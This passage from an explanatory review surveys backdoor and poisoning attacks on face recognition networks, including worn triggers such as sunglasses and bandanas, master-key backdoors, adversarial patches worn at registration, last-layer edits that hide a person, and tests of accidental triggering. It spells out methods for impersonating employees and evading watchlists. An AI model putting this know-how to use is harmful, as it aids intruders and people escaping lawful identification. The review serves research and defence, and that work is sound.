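| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Target | Target |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Target | Not sure |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Own name | Not sure |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Own name | Own name |

Without a threshold, impersonation and evasion both succeed in the first two rows and fail in the others. With the threshold, impersonation succeeds only in the first row, while evasion succeeds in the first three. A trigger too weak for impersonation at the gate could therefore still be strong enough for evasion at the station.

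A security team can't protect both the gate and the station by moving the match threshold in the same direction. Raising it at the gate shuts out more impostors, and wrongly rejected employees can go to the reception desk. Raising it at the station reduces false alarms but lets more wanted people through unnoticed, because the camera gives no alert when it finds no match.

### Why verification is harder to attack

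The Berkeley and Chicago models chose from a fixed list of names that included the target. Systems that compare embeddings, as a phone does when it checks its owner's face, have no such list inside the network. Engineers train the network on the faces of thousands of other people and discard the part that outputs names. A company using the network then stores an embedding for each employee. This is called open-set recognition, because the people to be recognised need not appear in the training data.

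An attacker who poisons the training set of such a network can still label sunglasses wearers as one person, but that person must be in the training collection. It may be an actor, who has probably never registered at the company. The backdoor may then map all sunglasses wearers to the actor's part of the embedding space, where there are no employee records. The attacker can label the photographs with the senior employee's name only if the senior employee is also in the training collection.

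Le Roux and colleagues describe a way around this that needs an accomplice. An insider registers at the company while wearing the trigger, so the stored embedding also falls in the region the backdoor reserves for wearers. Anyone who later wears the same trigger gets a similar embedding and matches the insider. Earlier backdoors of this kind required control of the loss function as well as the data, but Le Roux and colleagues report that poisoned data alone is enough. They tested only impersonation, and they used software to add the trigger patterns to images.

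They also criticise most earlier research for testing fixed lists of people, which they consider unrealistic for modern face recognition. The criticism applies to the main results with worn objects. A 100% success rate with sunglasses shows that a network can learn to link them to a name on its list, which is a different task from matching a stranger to a record created a year later.

### One face that matches everyone

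Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, removed the need to choose a target. The attacker claims to be any registered user and shows their own face, which is the trigger, and the system confirms the claim. This works even for users who register after the attack.

The network Guo and colleagues attacked compares two photographs and returns the probability that both show the same person, with anything above 0.5 counting as a match. It turns each photograph into 1,792 numbers, takes the absolute differences between corresponding numbers, and passes them through two more layers to reach a decision. Guo and colleagues started from a pretrained network and trained only those last two layers, leaving the layers that turn faces into numbers unchanged.

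The training data contained more than 20 million pairs of photographs, made from about 2.9 million pictures of 8,077 people. Half of the pairs showed the same person twice. To plant the backdoor, the researchers took 1%, 2% or 3% of all the pairs, replaced one picture in each with a photograph of the attacker, and labelled the pair "same person". They had only ten photographs of the attacker, so with 1% of the pairs altered, each photograph would have appeared in about 20,000 pairs with other people's faces.

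The three researchers took turns as the attacker. They tested three new photographs of each attacker, taken with different cameras and in different light, against one picture each of 5,749 people who were not in the training data. The table gives the range of success rates across the nine photographs, then across the three attackers when each could try all three photographs.

| Poisoned pairs | One try | Three tries |
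|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% |
| 2% | 82–97% | 95–99% |
| 3% | 85–98% | about 99% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs was 94.5% before the attack and at least 93.1% after it. The worst photograph showed its owner from the side, while most of the training photographs were frontal.

Three tries helped less than three independent tries would have. For the third researcher, the three photographs succeeded 79%, 56% and 73% of the time at the 1% level. If the tries had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in 97.5% of cases, but the actual figure was 86%. The attack evidently fails against some registered faces whichever photograph the attacker uses.

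The master-key backdoor shows that poisoning can defeat verification of people the network has never seen, but it provides no evidence about worn objects. Its trigger is the attacker's own face, which can't be given to someone else as an object can. Guo and colleagues suggest that others might trigger the backdoor by showing the camera a picture of the attacker, but they left that for future work. They also assumed that the attacker fully controls training, which the insider at the staff entrance does not. The backdoor would not help anyone evade the watchlist at the railway station either, because a face that matches everybody on the list would set off an alarm every time.

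The design of the network probably matters too. Trained decision layers can learn to treat some differences between two faces as proof that they match. Many systems have no such layers and measure only the angle between two embeddings, which makes a master-face backdoor much harder to build. If the registered people's embeddings were all perpendicular to one another, the squares of one face's similarities to them could add up to no more than 1. With a threshold of 0.35, one face could then match at most eight people, because 8 × 0.35² is 0.98 and a ninth match would take the sum past 1. Real embeddings are only roughly perpendicular, so the limit is not exact, but it is far below thousands. Le Roux and colleagues likewise report that master-face backdoors have limitations on networks without decision layers.

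### A patch worn at registration

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and tamper with the stored record. Li and colleagues had already done this in 2020, when they proposed installing their flickering LED lamps where people register, so that the system would save a face with coloured stripes on it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, replaced the lamps with something the insider can wear. (They are a different group from Chen, Liu and colleagues, who planted the glasses backdoor in 2017.)

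The insider registers while wearing a printed patch over the area around the eyes, so the system stores an embedding of the insider's face with the patch on it. Anyone who later wears a copy of the patch is likely to match the stored record. In one proposed scenario, a student registers this way at a university and then sells copies of the patch to people who want to get in.

The attack relies on a weakness in ordinary face recognition networks. In a test on 1,000 pairs of photographs of different celebrities, covering the eyes or nose in both photographs made the embeddings much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. Networks apparently depend on a few small areas to tell people apart. The patch covers the most important of these and puts the same printed features on every wearer.

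Its pattern has to be computed, like that of the printed adversarial glasses. A program starts with about 50 photographs of other people from the internet, adds the patch to each, and adjusts the colours to maximise the average similarity

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(f(x_i\oplus p),\,f(x_v\oplus p)\big)$$

where *f* gives the embedding of a photograph, *x*ᵢ is one of the *n* collected faces, *x*ᵥ is the insider's face, and ⊕ *p* means "with patch *p* added". The patch is on both sides of the comparison. In an ordinary adversarial attack it would be on one side only, since the stored photograph would show a bare face.

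The attack transfers much more easily to a network the attacker has never seen if the patch is worn at registration as well as at the gate. In a digital test, the researchers computed patches on one network and tried them on five others. Patches worn only at the gate worked on 24% to 69% of faces, depending on the network, while patches also worn at registration worked on 98% to 99.96%. In trials with volunteers and five commercial face recognition services, the registered patch let 2 to 24 of 25 insider-attacker pairs match, depending on the service.

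The threshold also mattered a great deal in the digital tests on those services. On Huawei's, patched faces had an average similarity score of 0.90, just short of the threshold of 0.93, and only 19% passed. On ArcSoft's, the average was 0.98 against a threshold of 0.80, and all of them passed. The companies' scores may not be on the same scale, and Chen, Shen and colleagues suspect that Huawei also had a more robust model or some way of detecting the patch.

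The network has not learned any hidden behaviour, although the researchers call this a backdoor attack. Le Roux and colleagues classify it as an adversarial example at the registration stage. Removing poisoned photographs from the training set would not stop it, and replacing the network might not help either if the company registered everyone again from the same saved pictures. The stored picture shows a printed patch over the person's eyes, so a receptionist who takes the photograph can stop the attack, but few of the users Chen, Shen and colleagues surveyed had been supervised when they registered.

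The gate's log would record every visitor as the insider, who registered under their own name, so someone investigating a break-in would know whom to question first. With poisoned training photographs, the name in the log belongs to a victim who may know nothing about the attack.

### Backdoors that only hide someone

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir built a backdoor that only helps a person evade recognition, but its trigger is again a face. The attacker picks a person and edits the network so that it no longer matches any two photographs of them. The person wears nothing special, which is an advantage at a border crossing. One use that Zehavi and colleagues mention is hiding somebody from airport cameras that look for wanted people.

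The edit needs no training. The attacker runs several photographs of the person through the network and averages their embeddings to find the direction *u* in which they point, scaled to length 1. Then they change the network's last layer so that it removes this direction from every embedding *v*:

$$v' = v-(u\cdot v)\,u$$

Suppose two photographs of the person have embeddings of length 1, each with a component of 0.9 along *u*, and the remainders point in unrelated directions. Before the edit, their similarity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a clear match. The edit leaves only the remainders, so the similarity falls to 0. The edit barely affects other people, because an unrelated embedding of 512 numbers typically has a component of only about 0.04 along *u*. A similarity of 0.81 between two photographs of somebody else would fall to about 0.8096.

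Zehavi and colleagues tried this on ten celebrities, one at a time. The edited network failed to match two photographs of the chosen celebrity 97.0% to 98.3% of the time, while its accuracy on other people fell by at most 0.1 percentage points from 99.35%. Hiding all ten in the same network changed each failure rate by about one percentage point at most. Because the photographs no longer match one another, the person gains unlinkability as well as anonymity.

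A similar edit makes two people match each other. It succeeded in 98.5% of pairs for Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, and is in effect a one-to-one impersonation attack that works in both directions. Both edits require access to the finished network. An attacker could download a public model, change its last layer and upload it again as an improved version, but the insider who adds photographs to a folder could not make either edit.

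People can also try to hide by altering their own photographs. *Fawkes*, a 2020 privacy tool co-developed by Emily Wenger, slightly changes a person's pictures so that a model trained on them fails to recognise the person later. Zehavi and colleagues object that this protects the person only in comparisons with the altered pictures, so two unaltered images from street cameras still match each other.

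None of these objects makes every wearer unrecognisable. A dirty-label attack could in principle create one that does if the attacker gave the poisoned photographs many wrong names instead of one. Suppose the staff entrance has 100 employees and the insider adds 200 photographs of sunglasses wearers, two under each name. If the sunglasses were the only thing the network could learn from these photographs, it would minimise its loss on them by giving each name a probability of 1%. A system with a threshold of 0.85 would then reject every wearer. The poisoned photographs would also be much harder to find, because each employee's folder of 42 would contain only two, whereas using one name would put all 200 in a single folder of 240.

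This might not work, because the network might memorise the individual photographs, as the networks in Chicago seem to have done with earrings, and it would still learn the employees' faces from their clean photographs. Le Roux and colleagues also shuffled the labels of trigger images, but they hoped to make the trigger match many people. Nobody seems to have tested the idea with real wearers and evasion as the goal.

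The trigger could also act before recognition begins. Face recognition systems usually have a separate network that finds the face in the camera's picture, and if it misses a person's face, the system never compares that person with anyone. Le Roux and colleagues report that researchers have planted backdoors that make general object detectors miss objects. They themselves test face-detector backdoors that instead create false faces or misplace the eyes and mouth, which helps with impersonation.

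Any test of evasion with worn objects would have to separate the effect of the backdoor from the ordinary effect of covering a face. Chen, Shen and colleagues surveyed 73 people who had used face recognition, and 59 said that a system had at some time failed to recognise them, while 35 said that one had taken them for somebody else. The survey doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that people can go unrecognised without an attacker. A sunglasses backdoor therefore accounts only for the failures beyond those that occur when people wear the same glasses in front of an untampered model. Impersonation is easier to attribute to a backdoor, because an untampered model rarely picks the attacker's chosen target by chance.

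## What happens when other people wear something similar?

Someone at the staff entrance will eventually wear glasses or a hat that resembles the attacker's trigger. In the published tests, the rate at which look-alikes set off backdoors ranged from 0% to 100%. The rate seems to depend mostly on what people wear in the correctly labelled training photographs. When nobody in those photographs wore glasses, a backdoor planted with one pair of sunglasses responded to all 15 other pairs that Wenger and colleagues tried.

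### Why an everyday object is a poor secret

Someone who wears an object similar to the trigger may activate the backdoor by accident. Sunglasses are on sale to everyone, and many people already own a pair much like the attacker's. An ordinary object lets the attacker pass a guard without attracting attention, but other people are also more likely to wear one like it. A conventional software backdoor with a secret password is almost impossible to activate by chance, since there are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters. Wenger and colleagues regard accidental activation as a weakness specific to physical triggers, because a digital pattern is far less likely to appear in an ordinary photograph.

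Someone wearing a similar object can set off the backdoor by accident and expose the attack. Wenger and colleagues warn that the model's owner might become suspicious, perhaps while still training or checking the model, and then look for the backdoor and remove it. Dao and colleagues add that innocent wearers could report the fault.

How soon anyone complains would depend on what the system controls. If the camera at the staff entrance mistakes another employee for the senior one, the door still opens, so that person may notice nothing. The mistake shows up in the entrance log, or when the person's hours are missing from the records. At a railway station with a watchlist, if the backdoor's target is a wanted person, the system would send police to an innocent passenger, who would complain.

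Frequent accidental activations also make the backdoor easier to notice. If ten employees arrive in hats on a cold morning and each hat has an independent 50% chance of activating the backdoor, the log will have an average of five extra entries under the senior employee's name, and the chance of none is about 0.1%. In practice the outcome probably depends on the hat, so the same few people would be misidentified as the senior employee every morning, which would make the cause easier to trace.

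### Twenty-six accessories and fifteen pairs of sunglasses

Wenger and colleagues measured accidental activation in *Supplementary Materials for "Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World"*. They tested the sunglasses and the bandana, which were strong triggers and also resemble many things people wear. They took new photographs of their volunteers in 26 common accessories, including headbands, hats, eyeglasses, masks, scarves and jewellery. For each accessory they calculated a false positive rate, the share of photographs in which it activated the backdoor.

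With the bandana as the trigger, more than half of the 26 accessories had a false positive rate above 50%. Hats and headbands of several colours had very high rates. Clean accuracy did not reveal these misidentifications because it was measured on photographs of volunteers wearing none of the accessories. On that test, the models scored 94% to 100%, depending on the network.

The sunglasses models worked much better for the attacker. Their false positive rate averaged 20% over the 26 accessories. Wenger and colleagues then tried 15 other pairs of sunglasses, and only one pair caused any false positives.

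They looked for the reason and found that three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in the clean training photographs. They removed those three people, trained new sunglasses models on the other seven, and repeated the tests.

| Trigger | People in the clean training photographs | 26 common accessories | 15 other pairs of sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandana | ten, three of them in eyeglasses | more than half had a rate above 50% | not reported |
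| Sunglasses | ten, three of them in eyeglasses | 20% on average | 14 pairs at 0%, one above 0% |
| Sunglasses | seven, none in eyeglasses | above 50% on average | all 15 pairs at 100% |

The researchers most likely left photographs of the target out of this count, though they seem to have included them in their main experiments. If they had included them here, no pair of sunglasses could have scored 0% unless the models also failed to recognise the target. The 20% therefore probably consists of real mistakes.

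Some of those mistakes might have happened without a backdoor, since a mask or scarf hides part of the face. It is unclear how many, because the supplement gives no false positive rates for untampered models. The case of the Hanoi target who wore dark eyeglasses suggests that a chance resemblance can sometimes be enough. But an untampered model would be very unlikely to give one chosen name to everybody in all 15 pairs, so the results for the seven-person models must come mainly from the backdoor.

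### What the eyeglasses taught the model

A backdoor meant for one particular pair of sunglasses may also respond to other eyewear. The network is trained only on photographs and names, so it can reduce its loss with any feature that separates the poisoned photographs from the clean ones. If nobody in the clean photographs wears anything over their eyes, the presence of something over the eyes separates the two groups as well as the exact shape of the frame does, and nothing in training favours learning the exact shape.

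If the three volunteers contributed an average number of photographs and wore eyeglasses in all of them, about 128 of the 428 clean training photographs showed someone in eyeglasses and were labeled with the correct name. A model that named everyone in glasses as the target would mislabel those photographs, so it has to find something that the attacker's sunglasses have and the eyeglasses lack.

An invented example shows how this can also protect wearers of other sunglasses. Suppose the network detects five features of eyewear: a bridge across the nose, arms running to the ears, dark lenses, the shape of the attacker's frame and the tint of the attacker's lenses. The attacker's pair has all five, other sunglasses have the first three, and eyeglasses have only the first two. The network adds up the weights of the features present and identifies the wearer as the target when the total passes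 a cut-off. The cut-off lies halfway between the totals for the poisoned photographs and for the clean photographs closest to them.

| On the face | Score when no clean photograph shows eyeglasses | Score when some clean photographs show eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Eyeglasses | 2 | 0 |
| Other sunglasses | 3 | 1 |
| The attacker's sunglasses | 5 | 3 |
| Cut-off | 2.5 | 1.5 |

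In the middle column every feature has a weight of 1, because all five are equally good at separating the attacker's sunglasses from a bare face. Other sunglasses score 3 and set off the backdoor. In the last column the bridge and the arms have no weight, because they also appear in photographs labelled with the correct name. Only the lenses, the frame shape and the tint still count. Other sunglasses share just one of these, so they score 1 and do not set off the backdoor, even though no clean photograph showed sunglasses.

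Real networks don't have a list of five features, and nobody has checked which features the Chicago models used. The example also leaves out hats and scarves. When the researchers removed the eyeglass wearers, the average rate at which the 26 other accessories activated the backdoor rose from 20% to over 50%, and most of those accessories were not eyewear. The seven-person models may have learned something as broad as "an unusual object on or near the face". This could also explain why, in the ten-person models, 14 of the 15 other pairs of sunglasses never activated the backdoor, while accessories overall did so 20% of the time. The clean photographs apparently included eyewear but no hats or masks, so they could not have taught the network to treat hats and masks as ordinary.

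Removing the three eyeglass wearers also reduced the list from ten names to seven and removed nearly a third of the clean photographs. Neither change is likely to explain a jump from 0% to 100% on 14 pairs of sunglasses. If the injection rate stayed at 0.25, the target's name would cover about 36% of the training photographs instead of 33%, which is almost the same imbalance. Still, removing three volunteers who didn't wear glasses would have been a useful control, as would keeping all ten people and photographing the three eyeglass wearers again without their glasses.

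### Why did Chen and colleagues find no accidents?

Chen and colleagues tested images with a different object from the trigger, left out any that showed the target, and counted how many the model still identified as the target. They reported a rate of 0% in every test, which they call the "attack success rate with a wrong key". They also dropped their usual requirement that the model be at least 85% confident, which made the test stricter because even a weak preference for the target's name would have counted as a misidentification.

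The wrong glasses triggered the backdoor 0% of the time, whether they were drawn solid or faint, on both the small DeepID network and the pretrained VGG-Face. The rate was also 0% in the experiment with five friends. The paper shows one wrong pair of reading glasses and one wrong pair of sunglasses as examples, but it doesn't give the number of wrong pairs. It also doesn't specify whether the friends wore the wrong glasses or software drew them.

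The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Chen and colleagues tested a glasses backdoor only with other glasses. When Wenger and colleagues did the same with their ten-person models, 14 of 15 pairs had a 0% rate of accidental activation. A test of two of those 15 pairs, picked at random, would have had an 87% chance of finding no accidental activations. Most of the accidental activations in Wenger and colleagues' study came from the seven-person models and from hats, headbands and other accessories, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

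The clean data is the most likely reason the Berkeley models did not behave like the seven-person ones, though this is an inference. Some of the 1,283 people in the YouTube collection must wear glasses. If one in ten did, there would be about 128, each labeled with the correct name. In Chicago, three such people were enough to make a large difference.

The networks' earlier training is a less convincing explanation. Wenger and colleagues also started from networks trained on large public collections of faces, which surely included celebrities in glasses and hats. Accidents still happened when the researchers retrained the last layers on photographs without such objects. The deciding factor seems to be the set of photographs that the company uses for retraining.

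Several other differences could have helped to keep the Berkeley figure at zero:

- Chen and colleagues' models chose among 1,283 names. If an unfamiliar pair of glasses merely confused a model and it guessed at random, it would name the target about 0.08% of the time. With ten names, random guessing would produce the target's name 10% of the time.
- The Chicago training set was weighted towards the target's name, while Chen and colleagues balanced the names.
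- Drawn glasses hardly vary, so a network can learn one exact pattern. A network that has to accept real sunglasses at many angles may accept other glasses too.

The number of names and the imbalance cannot explain rates of 100%, although they may have raised the lower ones. The looser pattern may have contributed, but the ten-person models were trained on equally varied photographs and still did not respond to 14 of the 15 other pairs. To settle the question, researchers could remove everyone in glasses from the YouTube images, plant the same backdoor and test it with the wrong glasses. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the later studies of worn triggers did this.

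If the clean data is the main reason, a company's choice of photographs affects how precise a backdoor becomes. Everyday pictures would show some employees in glasses, hats and scarves, and the network would learn to ignore most of these. This would help the attacker, because the backdoor would respond to little besides the real trigger. Bare-faced portraits, like passport photographs, would produce a backdoor that responds to many other objects, so strangers could set it off more easily and the company would probably discover it sooner.

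### Adding photographs of look-alikes

An attacker can supply the missing variety. Wenger and colleagues suggest adding photographs of people in objects that resemble the trigger, labelled with the people's real names. They call this false positive training. If there are *q* such photographs *x″*, each with its correct name *y*, the training problem from the staff entrance has three sums instead of two:

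$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)\;+\;\sum_{k=1}^{q}\ell(\theta,x''_k,y_k)$$

The poisoned photographs in the middle sum train the network to name the target when a bandana is present. The photographs in the last sum penalise it for doing so when the bandana is not the attacker's. To make both sums small, the network has to use whatever distinguishes the attacker's bandana from the others.

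The researchers tested this only on the bandana. They photographed their volunteers in five more bandanas of randomly chosen styles and colours, added the pictures to the training data under the correct names, and retrained the ten bandana models, one for each possible target. Then they repeated the test with the same 26 accessories. False positive rates fell considerably, but not all to zero.

Adding photographs of five bandanas, and no other accessories, also reduced accidental triggering by other accessories. This fits the idea that the earlier models had learned something broad that those accessories share with a bandana, such as cloth across the head or face. It also suggests that an attacker doesn't need to anticipate everything people might wear.

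The supplement doesn't report how often the real bandana still worked after the retraining or whether clean accuracy changed, both of which matter to the attacker. A network retrained to ignore similar bandanas might also fail to respond to the real one when it is folded differently or half in shadow. The more closely the added objects resemble the trigger, the finer the details that distinguish them, and a camera at an entrance may not capture those details.

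The extra photographs are correctly labelled, which helps an insider because a reviewer who checked the labels would find nothing wrong. But the insider would need pictures of colleagues wearing a range of similar objects as well as the trigger. This would be harder still for an outsider who poisons the data with photographs of friends, because the friends are not on the company's list and their photographs have no correct label. The outsider would have to obtain pictures of people on the list or paste similar objects onto those people's existing photographs. Nobody has tested pasting for this purpose.

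Choosing a rarer object is simpler. Wenger and colleagues advise an attacker to pick something unusual enough to avoid accidents but common enough not to attract attention. The two triggers they tested show how narrow that range is, because the bandana was too similar to other headwear and the sunglasses were distinctive only because three volunteers wore eyeglasses. They did not run the test on their stickers, tattoos or tape. Other people might be less likely to have a filled-in tattoo of an odd shape than to wear similar sunglasses, while a model could easily confuse a strip of white tape with a plaster.

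Accidental triggers also help a defender who suspects a backdoor. A search through a set of common accessories, like the one Raj and colleagues propose, could turn up objects that the attacker never meant to use as triggers.

### Look-alikes in the Hanoi study

Dao and colleagues also examined accidental activation in the 2024 version of their study. Their collection has 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers, with seven accessories as triggers. In the later version, they report 13,134 photographs of the volunteers with a trigger or with no accessory. Most of the roughly 8,100 others probably show volunteers wearing look-alikes, which the researchers call false triggers, although they may have counted differently in the two versions.

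Their poisoned images are correctly labelled and never visibly show the trigger. The network therefore gets less exact information about the object than real photographs would give it, so one might expect look-alikes to be at least as much of a problem as in Chicago.

The Hanoi backdoors also differ in having one intended wearer, so two kinds of accident are possible. The intended wearer may put on a similar object, or somebody else may put on the trigger itself. The attacker can prevent only the first, by being careful about what the intended wearer puts on.

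Dao and colleagues added what they call repel terms to the calculation that chooses the colour changes, to reduce accidental activation. Like false positive training, these terms are meant to make the network respond to the trigger but not to things like it. The attacker has to decide in advance which look-alikes to guard against, as Wenger and colleagues did with their five bandanas.

The researchers chose the false triggers by their own judgement of what looked similar, which is a reasonable start but may not match how a network responds. In Chicago, hats set off a bandana backdoor while most other sunglasses failed to set off a sunglasses backdoor, and few people would have guessed both results from looking at the objects. Tests designed this way can therefore miss the accessories that matter most. Photographing people as they arrive at a building, in whatever they are wearing, would give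 a better estimate of how often people set off a backdoor by accident.

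## How far do the volunteer results carry over to a working system?

The volunteer results carry over only partly to a working system. Large worn objects still set off the backdoor in blurred and noisy photographs, and in video that researchers shot later with a different phone. Steep angles and poor light interfered much more. A commercial system also has to do more than most of the models in these studies, because it must find the face in the picture, straighten it, perhaps check that it belongs to a live person, and compare it with stored records. One study tested real accessories on a network that compares faces, and another ran complete systems on pictures with triggers drawn by software. Nobody seems to have tested a real accessory on a complete system.

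### Who was photographed?

In addition to the four studies already discussed, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) photographed people in green glasses and bandanas for *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. The five studies compare as follows.

| Study | People photographed | Photographs of them | Wearers' faces also in training? | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
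| Chen and colleagues | 5 friends | 50 | No | DeepID and VGG-Face, 1,283 names |
| Wenger and colleagues | 10: six white, three Asian, one Black; six women, four men | 3,205, with a Samsung Galaxy S9 | Yes | VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50, ten names in the main tests |
| Xue and colleagues | Not stated | 20 for each test setting | Not stated | VGG-Face, 100 names |
| Dao and colleagues | 10, all Asian | 13,134 | Yes | ResNet50, 100 names |
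| Wang and colleagues | Not stated | 100, half with a trigger | No, the training faces came from the web | ResNet-50, compares embeddings |

The largest groups had ten people, a small sample for judging whether a trigger works on everyone. If an object failed on a quarter of the population, a random group of ten would have a 6% chance of including none of those people. Taking more photographs of the same ten faces doesn't change that. Averages also hide differences between individuals. If the bandana failed one time in five on a single volunteer and never on the others, the Chicago average would drop by only two percentage points.

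Neither group of ten volunteers was varied enough to show whether the attack's success depends on who wears the object. Everyone in Hanoi was Asian, and the only Black volunteer in Chicago was a woman. Skin tone could matter for small marks such as stickers and white tape, which stand out more on some faces than on others, but Wenger and colleagues do not compare their volunteers by skin tone.

Other researchers can't easily fill the gap with existing data because, as Dao and colleagues noted in 2024, there was no public benchmark dataset for physical backdoor attacks.

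### Blurred, compressed and noisy pictures

A camera at a staff entrance may be out of focus, and the system may compress its pictures to save storage. Wenger and colleagues tested whether this would disable a backdoor by degrading their test photographs in three ways. The models were trained only on photographs that had not been degraded in these ways.

The first test used Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, over a window of up to 40 pixels, about 18% of the picture's width. The second used JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space. The third added random noise to the colour values, with a standard deviation of up to 60 on a scale of 0 to 255. At that maximum, about a third of the values move by more than 60 steps.

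They tested every object except the earrings. The sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest, kept a high attack success rate even when the degraded pictures noticeably lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary faces. For some of the smaller objects, attack success fell along with accuracy. Heavy blur probably blends a sticker a few pixels wide into the surrounding skin but leaves a dark band across the eyes visible.

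The sunglasses could therefore still open the door on a day when a dirty lens kept the system from recognising many honest employees. But the models may also have favoured the target's name whenever they were unsure, because so many of the training photographs were labelled with it. If a model gave the target's name to most badly blurred faces, the attack success rate would stay high whether or not anyone wore the trigger. The plots show clean accuracy and attack success, but not how often the model gave the target's name to degraded photographs without a trigger, which would show whether this happened.

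### New video of the bandana wearers

Wenger and colleagues also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana with an iPhone 11, in a different setting from the original photographs. They used MTCNN, a program that finds faces in pictures, to crop stills of the faces from the video. The bandana model identified 95% of these stills as the target, a few points below its result in the main experiment.

In the Berkeley test with five friends, the network could have learned the room or the camera instead of the glasses. The video partly resolves this doubt, because the trigger still worked with a different phone and background. Automatic cropping did not greatly weaken the trigger either, at least for an object worn on the face.

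The supplement does not give the number of people, videos or stills behind the 95%. A few seconds of video produce dozens of nearly identical frames, so the number of different situations may have been small. MTCNN also outputs only the faces it finds, so if the bandana kept it from finding a face, that frame would not have counted as a failure, even though at a real entrance the door would stay shut. The people and the bandana were the same as in training, so the video does not show what would happen with a stranger.

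### Test photographs that resemble the training photographs

Pasquini and Böhme (2020) pointed out in *Trembling triggers* that earlier tests of face recognition backdoors had used identical triggers during and after training. They argued that the danger in practice depends on how the model responds to a trigger that is only approximately the same.

Xue and colleagues make a related objection to the Chicago study, citing its 2020 version. They say that the wearers faced the camera at a suitable distance, and that the attack photographs were extremely similar to the poisoned ones in the training set.

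The objection is mostly fair. The Chicago pictures are mostly headshots from the front, and the poisoned ones came from the same collection as the test photographs, so of two pictures taken seconds apart, one could have been used for poisoning and the other for testing. The video resolves the concern about similar backgrounds but does much less to resolve the one about angle, because the supplement does not describe how far the volunteers turned their heads.

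Xue and colleagues compared ordinary poisoned photographs with ones that the training program kept changing at random, a method they call PTB (physical transformations for backdoors). The program could scale a picture to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its size, turn it sideways or up and down by up to 90 degrees, tilt it, change its brightness and add noise.

The table gives the results under difficult conditions. The ranges run from the least to the most successful of five targets.

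| Trigger | Success without the changes | Success with the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Black triangle on the face | 11% (0–35%) | 82% (60–95%) |
| Black-framed glasses | 9% (0–20%) | 79% (70–90%) |
| Black square on the forehead | 5% (0–25%) | 78% (65–90%) |
| Black square on the chin | 10% (0–30%) | 75% (65–85%) |

The 82% in the paper's summary is therefore the result for a triangle that people wouldn't normally wear to work. The glasses did nearly as well and are more relevant to an attacker. Under easy conditions, they succeeded 96% of the time without PTB and 100% with it, so an attacker who tested them only from the front would see little reason to use PTB.

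The changes are rough imitations. A flat photograph turned by 60 degrees shrinks to half its width, whereas a real head turned that far shows an ear and hides most of one lens. Even so, the changes helped a great deal.

Part of the gain may not come from the trigger, however. Xue and colleagues distorted only the poisoned photographs, all of which were labelled as the target. Over 30 rounds of training with 50 poisoned photographs, the network would have been trained on about 750 tilted, darkened or noisy faces. It could have learned that a distorted face belongs to the target, with or without the trigger. Ordinary test photographs would not reveal this, because they were not distorted. Photographing the same attacker under the same difficult conditions without the trigger would test for it, but Xue and colleagues do not report such a test. The similar rates for all four triggers fit either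 explanation.

The insider at the staff entrance can't use PTB because they don't control training, but a company might unintentionally do part of what PTB does. Engineers often apply random changes to all their training photographs to improve accuracy, as the Chicago team did. These changes would also give the poisoned photographs some variety. Since the clean photographs would go through the same changes, the network could not use distortion as a sign of the target.

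How much this matters depends on where the camera is. People at a staff entrance look straight at the camera from a short distance, in light that hardly changes, so the easy conditions and the Chicago photographs are fairly realistic there. Cameras in a railway station capture faces from above, in motion and half turned away, so the success rates of 5% to 11% are a better guide there, unless the attacker has supplied varied photographs or controls training.

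### Finding and straightening the face

The detector, the network that finds the face, also marks a few points on it, including the eyes. Le Roux and colleagues describe the next step, alignment, in which the software shifts, rotates and scales the picture until the eyes reach fixed positions. In their pipeline, the eyes lie a third of the way down the picture, at 30% and 70% of its width, which puts them about 45 pixels apart in a picture 112 pixels wide.

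Alignment should help an attacker who uses glasses, because it puts the lenses in nearly the same place in every picture. It would remove some of the variation that caused problems for Xue and colleagues, such as head tilt, but it cannot restore a lens that was hidden from the camera. Dark lenses might cause the detector to misplace the eyes, which would leave the aligned face crooked. The Chicago team gave its models whole headshots except in the video, so its main results include none of these effects.

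Many systems also contain an antispoofing network, which distinguishes a live person from a printed photograph or a screen. None of the volunteer studies in the table included one in its face tests.

### Real accessories and a network that compares faces

Most of the volunteer studies used a network that picks a name from a fixed list. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoor methods made for such networks work badly on open-set systems. It proposes a new loss function that plants backdoors more effectively, but an attacker must control training to use it. *Backdoor Learning on Siamese Networks Using Physical Triggers* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for networks that compare two faces and applies it to FaceNet, a well-known network of this kind.

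The physical test by Wang and colleagues comes closer to the situation of a stranger at the door, because they did not photograph anyone for the training set. Instead, an image-editing program based on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures, added green glasses or a bandana to existing pictures of faces. The language model GPT-4 then checked whether the object was there and looked natural. If the check failed, the program tried again, up to three times per picture. Since the program drew the object anew on every face, its shape, angle and lighting varied, and Xue and colleagues had found this kind of variety very useful.

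Wang and colleagues trained their network on CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of about 500,000 photographs of 10,575 people. They poisoned 1% of the photographs, about 5,000, and labeled them all with the name of one person, the target. The average person in the collection has only 47 photographs, so about 99% of those under the target's name would have shown somebody else. The attack therefore relies on nobody checking the photographs.

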